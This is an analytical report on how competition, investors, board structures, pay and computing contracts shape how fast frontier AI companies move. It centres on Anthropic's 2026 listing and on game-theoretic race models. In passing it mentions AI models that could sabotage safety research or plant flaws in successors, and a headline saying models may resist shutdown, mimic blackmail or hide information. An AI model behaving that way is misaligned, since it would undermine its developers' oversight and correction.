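# Speed, safety and the chief executive: competition, investors, pay and corporate governance at frontier AI companies to 2030

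## The decisions AI company leaders face, and who has a say in them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A handful of people run them, and some of them say publicly that the systems they are building could be very dangerous. One such company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its prospectus (the S-1) told investors that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers do not build and deploy it responsibly. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", whatever the business or political pressure. But in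 NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts thought that the demands of public shareholders could cloud such decisions, including whether to hold back a risky model when the delay would hurt the share price.

The promise is harder to keep when keeping it costs money. Suppose Anthropic has finished training a model, customers expect it next month, the company has already reserved the computing capacity to run it, and the safety staff ask for more tests. Sharma (2026) describes roughly this situation in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. He suggests that before any launch, a board should have its finance chief work out which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, forecasts and managers' pay. All of these costs would fall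 on the company, and they would start immediately.

Revenue can react quickly too. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had a lackluster debut, and the company ended November 2026 with $50 billion of annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year), about the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The figures come from unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). GPT-6.2 was disappointing rather than delayed, so it is only a loose comparison for a company that holds back its best model. But such a company is also selling a weaker product than it could, and its customers can go elsewhere.

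Much of the harm from haste would fall on people outside the company. Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A model could also do less extreme harm, such as helping criminals attack other people's computers or power grids. Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so the victims would bear any damage beyond the company's assets and insurance. The company would bear some of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so even a purely selfish developer would spend something on safety, but less than the people at risk would want.

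### What there is to decide

A company's pace results from at least six decisions, not from its chief executive choosing a speed directly. These decisions are made at different times, and some are easier to reverse than others.

- How much computing power to order. This comes years ahead of everything else. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), Amodei called it a "real dilemma": data centers can take several years to set up, and nobody knows how fast the demand for AI will grow in the meantime. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic had committed itself to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.
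- When to start a training run, and whether to stop one. A run is the long computation that produces a model. Anthropic tells investors that a run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars, and fail anyway. A leader who stops one over a safety worry loses the time as well as the money.
- Whether to use a new model inside the company. Outsiders seldom see this decision, and it may matter more than release. Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, safety research included. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) could undermine that work or plant flaws in the next generation of models.
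- When to release a model, to whom, and with which restrictions. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed how well it could find and exploit unknown security holes. On 9 June it put Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on general sale, and it went on restricting the original to selected partners. Release, then, has many settings between yes and no. Anthropic describes these choices as regular judgement calls, and it admits in the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported, that it may fail to spot which capabilities need restricting.
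- What to disclose: test results, incidents, and the leaders' own opinion of the danger. Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's prospectus is. Nolan calls its warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both could be right about a filing with some 94 pages of risk factors in which extinction gets a brief mention.
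- Whether to list on the stock market at all. Listing brings in money, and with it owners who watch the share price every day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put his company's listing on hold in September 2026 and gave safety as the reason, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. By December OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

The third decision, internal use, deserves more attention than it usually gets. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. Its researchers attributed most of the acceleration to the AI tools that Anthropic's own staff use, NPR reported. If that is correct, a company can postpone a release and win praise for its restraint while its internal use of AI continues to speed up development.

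### Who controls the companies

The five frontier developers that matter most here differ in who can overrule whom. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The other three are ordinary business corporations.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls it | Listed? |
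| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints all the directors | No |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board; the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google | Ordinary corporation, owned by Alphabet | Alphabet's co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Yes, through Alphabet |
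| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, through shares with extra votes | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, through shares with extra votes | Yes, since June 2026 |

The OpenAI row relies on the company's own accounts, *Our structure* and *Built to benefit everyone*, and the Anthropic row on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Founder control is common in this industry, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Anthropic's share classes partly to Zuckerberg and Musk. At Meta and SpaceX the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, with enough votes to decide most shareholder matters alone, so he is hard to dismiss whether he is reckless or careful.

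Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The nonprofit that is supposed to restrain OpenAI therefore gains financially when the company's value rises, although it can spend the money only on its charitable mission.

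### What each party can do

Chief executives have the most direct say, because they set the plan that everyone else reacts to. Developers' published safety policies, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do before going ahead, often confirm this. Under Anthropic's policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the plans that follow from it. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment when the case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway.

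Boards of directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and can refuse to approve large plans. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says its members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But directors see mostly what management shows them, and replacing the chief executive is a drastic way to settle whether one model needs six more weeks of tests. The bodies above the boards are even further removed from such decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss Amodei; it can only elect and remove the directors who could. OpenAI's nonprofit has more specific powers, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, published by a campaign group, says the nonprofit holds approval rights over safety and security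 decisions and can halt the release of a model.

Shareholders vote on directors and some large transactions, but at a founder-controlled company, public shareholders' votes rarely decide the outcome. They influence the company mainly by selling shares or declining to buy them. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the wealth of insiders who hold shares. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

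Employees have few formal powers but a good deal of practical power, because they build the models, could easily get jobs at rivals, and know things that directors don't. They can object, leave or go public. They are also owners. NPR put the combined holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. They therefore can't be expected to push only for caution, and Tallarita imagines the founders and employees joining forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

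Suppliers sell the chips and data-center capacity that AI companies need, and some of them are also rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary under its computing contracts. Both build models that compete with Claude. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also due to buy Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. A supplier in this position gains when Anthropic uses more computing power, but Anthropic warns its investors that such a supplier could also favor its own AI products when it allocates capacity.

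Governments can influence AI companies by regulating them and by buying or refusing to buy their products. In the United States, government purchasing has so far been the more visible influence, and it has not always favored restraint. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Amodei wants the government to have more regulatory power. In a June interview with ABC News, reported by Leath (2026) in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, he proposed letting it block the deployment of unsafe technology "in a narrow way".

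The people who would bear most of the harm from a bad decision appear nowhere on this list, except as voters and as customers.

### Three conflicts that are easy to confuse

When a developer moves too fast, commentators tend to blame "incentives" or "the profit motive". That lumps together three conflicts that can occur separately.

One conflict is between the leader and the shareholders. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for others (the agent) to serve their interests and not only his or her own. The textbook case is a chief executive who overpays himself or builds an empire with the owners' money. At a frontier developer the conflict can run in either direction. A founder who wants to be first may take risks that investors would refuse, while one who fears catastrophe may give up profits they want. Anthropic warns of something close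 to the second case in its prospectus, saying that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic also says that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

Shareholders' interests can also conflict with the public's, because a company's decisions can harm people outside the company and its owners. This problem, known as an externality, would remain even if every chief executive served the shareholders perfectly, and it might well get worse. Share prices are also little help with the most extreme risks. The blogger thezvi, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, notes that the company might kill everyone, but that both would then perform identically. An investor choosing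 between them therefore has no reason to consider extinction. The line between shareholders and the public is blurred, though, since shareholders live in the same world as everyone else, and a pension fund with a little Anthropic stock also owns the banks and utilities that a cyberattack would hit.

Finally, each company is in conflict with its rivals. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each may refuse to slow down while the others keep going. Altman, who runs one of the two leading companies, has called the contest between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and "a bad thing", according to NPR. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to take as long as necessary.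 Anthropic did delay Mythos, which shows that it can hold a model back, but Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school told NPR that the delay came when the company's leaders felt they were ahead.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one conflict can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Tying a chief executive's pay to the share price aligns his interests more closely with those of shareholders but does nothing for the public. Shielding founders from investors protects reckless founders as well as cautious ones, and leaves both exposed to competition. A rule that binds every developer would ease the rivalry and could reduce harm to the public, but it would not stop a chief executive from enriching himself. The distinction also helps in judging a leader's claim that rivals leave no choice but to hurry. If computing bills, investors or the leader's own shares would keep up the pace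 even if rivals stopped tomorrow, competition is only part of the explanation.

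## Competition: why one company is reluctant to slow down alone

A company that holds back a model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone, including its rivals, gets some of the added safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem that later work often returns to. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the team that finishes first determines what happens to everyone.

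The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the highest score finishes first, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster, and it hits all the teams. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

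For companies, e can stand for the profits and influence they expect to lose if somebody else gets there first, so it needn't involve any hatred.

### Why a small lead buys little safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the follower might then cut its own precautions and overtake the leader. So the derivation starts with the follower's choice.

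1. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Letting the leader win is therefore worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
2. To overtake, the follower must make up the gap d by dropping its own safety just below s − d. It then wins, succeeds with roughly that probability, and gets 1 if it does. Overtaking is worth almost s − d.
3. The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d. Multiplying out gives s − se ≥ s − d, which simplifies to se ≤ d, or s ≤ d/e.
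4. At or below that level the leader wins anyway, so it gains nothing by being less safe. Above it, the follower overtakes. The leader settles at s = d/e, or at full safety if d is at least e, because s can't go above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues state this result for the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower, and overtaking is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, letting it win would be worth 0.25 and overtaking 0.3, so the follower would try to overtake. Halving e to 0.25 without changing either team's capability raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

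Even this is the optimistic reading. On the same payoffs, if ties go to the leader, a leader at 0.3 and a follower at 0.1 also have no reason to change. The leader would lose first place by adding any precaution, and the follower would rather see the leader win at 0.3 than win at 0.1 itself. The chance of disaster is then 70%. So d/e is the upper limit on the leader's safety, and two teams that expect the worst of each other can end up with less.

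### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

The paper also covers cases with more teams and cases where teams know less. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, and a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
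| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The paper usually finds that adding teams makes the outcome worse, as it does in every row of the table. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win when there are many teams.

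Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger. Total ignorance is always the safest case, but the order of the other two cases can change. In the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and μ raised to 3, the order reverses, and the chance of disaster is 16% when both teams know each other's capability and 8% when each knows only its own.

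All of this assumes that the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make a deal or punish a team that cheats. Companies that release models every few months and watch each other closely are in a different position, and the difference matters a good deal.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who say that AI companies are trapped in a race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. An assurance game (also known as a stag hunt) looks similar from outside, because both companies may well be racing. But in an assurance game each company would rather slow down if it were sure that the other would, and it races only because it isn't sure. Some made-up payoffs show the difference:

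| Outcome for a company | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the other slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down, the other races | 0 | 0 |

Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that is convinced its rival will slow down still does better by racing, which earns it a payoff of 4. For it to slow down, something from outside, such as a law or angry customers, has to change the payoffs. In the assurance game, a company will slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too.

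*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the general condition for how likely the other company must be to slow down for slowing down to be the better choice. If that probability is p, then with the assurance payoffs slowing down is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so slowing down is better if p is above one half. If a company left behind keeps some loyal customers, so that its worst outcome is 0.5 instead of 0, slowing down is better if p is above one third.

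Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, name five things that help companies cooperate on safety: trust, a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for a company that is careless while others are careful, and a large loss when nobody is careful. They add that repeated interaction can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. But if AI progress becomes fast enough, there may be only one round and no later chance to retaliate.

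Askell and colleagues also question whether being first brings much advantage. In many industries latecomers do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies do gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't abandon safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

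Advocates of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that description in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race and that people may overrate what the winner gets. If they are right about rivals, a company can't assume that its own speed won't affect theirs.

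### What newer models change

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background. There is no risk while the leading company's capability stays level with safety or below it, and the risk grows as capability moves ahead. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. By "pacing" they mean keeping capability level with safety. What happens depends on how large the risk is:

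- If the risk is low, the companies race. They also earn more from racing than from pacing, so there is no dilemma between them, and an agreement to slow down would offer them nothing. Only outsiders would want one.
- In a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, and both companies prefer pacing. This is an assurance game in all but name.
- If the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer stable. The leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

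The middle range of the hazard runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which it falls as the rival's capability grows, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's own example, at a hazard of 0.9, if the leader slows down and its rival does not, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, a small loss but enough to make racing the better reply.

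In this model, companies count only their own lost profits and agree on how large the risk is. A chief executive who privately thinks the risk is negligible will behave as in the low-risk case, however large the risk actually is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gets a bleaker result from a different assumption, that a company expects to suffer the same catastrophe whoever moves first. The catastrophe then makes no difference when the company compares going first with going second, so fear of it restrains nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear has some effect because the company in front sets the level of risk and can lower it by slowing down. Much depends on whether a leader believes that its own speed affects the outcome or only who gets the blame. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In its model, the loser of a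 safe race keeps part of the prize, and self-interest can favor a joint moratorium.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of these forces. His working paper covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper, each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

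| Case | Share of computing for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, early arrival counts half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, early arrival earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
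| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The model offers an explanation of why they would spend that much. Gan asks how much accumulated risk a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts the delay. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The requirement rises by 0.5 points because each lab counts only its third of the shared danger, and by another 7.5 because each wants to win the prize. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

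Those figures overstate the prize's role. If Gan removes the prize first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule closes. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the prize explains only 39% of the gap. The average of the two is about 65%, and it drops to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The order matters because the prize and the labs' failure to count all the danger they add strengthen each other.

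Two of his other results matter for a company that wants to be careful on its own. When one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. Extra safety work also leads labs to race harder, which cancels part of its benefit. If every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

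The models give opposite results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, knowing that a rival is close mainly tempts a team to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before anyone reacts, and the longer progress stays hidden, the harder pacing is to sustain. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased AI models would help. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets companies respond to what they learn, which seems closer to how the industry works.

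*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little evidence from people. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A stylized game is very different from corporate decision-making, but the first finding matches the race model, in which the danger starts with the follower, and the second suggests that competitors can reciprocate restraint.

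### "If we stop, someone less careful wins"

The argument from competition is the usual reply to calls for a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while the others carry on. Anthropic has relied on a version of it from the beginning. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that the company thought leading on safety required building advanced models, as well as writing papers about them.

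The argument is sound if four things are true together:

- The stop lasts longer than the company's lead. A company three months ahead can spend two of them on extra tests and still be first, so the argument has much more force against an open-ended halt to training than against a short delay.
- The rival that takes over would be less careful even with nobody chasing it.
- The rivals wouldn't slow down in return.
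- If the careful company stays in front, it will actually use its lead for safety when the time comes.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a careful company's AI would have an 80% chance of being safe, while its rival's would have a 70% chance if the two were racing and a 78% chance if the rival were left alone. If each company is equally likely to win the race, the overall chance of safety is 75% if the careful company stays in and 78% if it drops out. Dropping out is therefore safer, even though the company is more careful than its rival. If the rival's chance when left alone were only 60%, the careful company should stay in.

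The 2013 race model supports the argument less than one might expect. If the leader of a two-team race quits, the remaining team has no rival and takes every precaution. With three teams, the effect depends on the gap between the two that remain. With e = 0.5 and a leader 0.2 ahead, the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader quits and the new leader is only 0.05 ahead of the third team, the chance rises to 90%, but if the new leader is 0.4 ahead, it falls to 20%. A company therefore has a better case for staying when the rivals behind it are close to each other than when it has a single close rival. The model assumes that all teams understand the danger equally well, which people who use the argument usually deny. A rival who thinks the risk is imaginary would skimp on precautions even without competitors.

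Critics reply that every company can make this argument, and all but the least careful can make it truthfully, since each has a less careful rival. If they all act on it, they all keep racing. Governments can use the argument too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Defenders can answer that this is a case for binding everyone, and that until somebody does, it still matters which company leads. That seems right, but a company that makes this argument owes outsiders some evidence that it is the careful one. Anthropic told investors that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. Without comparable figures from its rivals,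 nobody can tell whether that is a lot.

Another objection is that a careful newcomer speeds up the rest. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, which gave OpenAI one more strong competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger, and in Gan's, going from two labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The best reply is that Anthropic could have been wrong to enter the race and still be right to stay in it now. In Gan's main case, a fifth lab changes nothing, because four are already going as fast as they can. Leaving also would not undo Anthropic's entry, since its staff, chips and customers would largely end up with its rivals.

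Leaders may also misjudge their lead. They know their own unreleased models but can only guess at their rivals', so Altman's "fog of war" is a fair description. In the example with d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, a leader that wrongly thinks its lead is 0.1 cuts its safety level from 0.4 to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Overestimating the lead is less harmful. A leader that thinks it is 0.4 ahead picks a safety level of 0.8 and loses to a better-informed follower with a safety level just under 0.6, but the chance of disaster falls to about 40%. A company that fears losing is more likely to underestimate its lead. Its rivals' released models show roughly where they stood over the past few months but give little indication of what they are training now.

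### How the companies put it

In June 2026 Anthropic stated its position on pausing AI development in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that do AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company favors a pause, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". According to the news site Parameter's summary, Anthropic also argued that a slowdown that lets less safety-conscious competitors catch up could leave the world in more danger.

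When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Their statements are consistent with an assurance game, but also with a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company gains if its rivals believe it and slow down. Actions that put a company at a competitive disadvantage are better evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back a new model that week after it did poorly in safety evaluations. OpenAI delayed that release without waiting for other companies to join it.

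Anthropic is blunter with investors. In the draft prospectus that leaked in September, it said that its revenue depends on launching new models and that it has to keep releasing more advanced ones to stay competitive. Its customers can also leave. The Los Angeles Times reported that nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* quotes a more hopeful line from the draft, that safe AI is "a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it". If Anthropic were confident that the market would reward safe AI, it would have less reason to fear careless rivals. But it also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain.

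The only part of Amodei's proposal that Anthropic will carry out alone is to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company. Its October filing, as thezvi reads it, says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, which he calls its core business plan. The filing also warns that automated research could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On this reading, Anthropic is saying that it must not lose the race to automate AI research, and also that winning may leave too little time for safety checks. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School describes the company as "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

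Recent trading suggests that falling behind is not very dangerous for a company, at least not yet. Anthropic had a poor third quarter in 2026 by its own standards, which thezvi attributes partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, and he expected the next model, Opus 5.5, to restore the company's position. Being a few months behind slowed Anthropic's growth somewhat, and the lead then changed hands again. Automated research could end that pattern if the first company to achieve it improves faster and faster and nobody can catch up. No one has shown that this would happen, but believing it is enough to affect how fast companies move. In Gan's model, if early arrival counts for twice as much, three labs raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 95%.

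## Planning to 2030: computing contracts signed before demand is known

A developer orders computing power before it makes its other decisions and before it knows what demand will be. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve. Anthropic attributes the revenue it now earns per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

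The wait is caused by shortages of memory chips, fiber-optic cable, electric power and undeveloped land, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors that permits, lawsuits and supply problems can hold up power connections. Anthropic has also reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that will arrive only between 2028 and 2031.

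Ordering too little computing capacity is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had to rely on $5 billion of capacity under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. The company named this as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

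Large orders usually come with a minimum payment. The supplier has to buy the chips and put up the building before the customer can use them, so it wants a guarantee of payment. In a draft prospectus quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." If such a contract had a $10 billion minimum, a customer that used $6 billion of computing would still pay $10 billion. A company can lower its forecast without penalty before it signs, but doing so afterwards doesn't reduce the minimum it owes.

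### Contracts, projections and spending plans

News reports often set the companies' computing figures side by side, although the figures measure different things.

| Company | Amount | What kind of figure it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months | Purchase commitments and leases, from its prospectus |
| OpenAI | $856 billion by the end of 2030 | Projection in a presentation that the Financial Times saw |
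| Google | Up to $205 billion in 2026 | Spending plan that its parent, Alphabet, gave investors |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 | Spending plan that it gave investors |
| Microsoft | $175 billion or $190 billion in 2026 | Press reports, which disagree |

Anthropic's total comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 and covers payments as late as 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). It equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The first public version of the prospectus, a week earlier, described the largest deals one by one, and Tom's Hardware collected their terms:

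| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, starting in stages from 2026 | Only after a default |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| SpaceX's AI subsidiary | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, at 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
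| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |
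| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract, but there is no fixed sum |

These deals add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion. The sum can't be matched exactly to the $895.4 billion because it mixes minimums, ceilings and estimates, and because the first filing also mentioned deals that it didn't describe. The SpaceX amount is a ceiling, and Anthropic can back out of it. The numbers also change quickly. In the draft that Reuters saw in late September, the SpaceX deals came to at most $84.5 billion and the whole program to $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use.

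OpenAI's $856 billion for computing is a forecast for 2026 to 2030. The company expects $840 billion of revenue over those years, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) adds $262 billion of other costs. Investors and lenders would have to cover the $278 billion gap. Some of the computing may already be under contract, but the projection itself does not oblige OpenAI to spend the money, and the company revises its projections. In February it gave investors a figure of about $600 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

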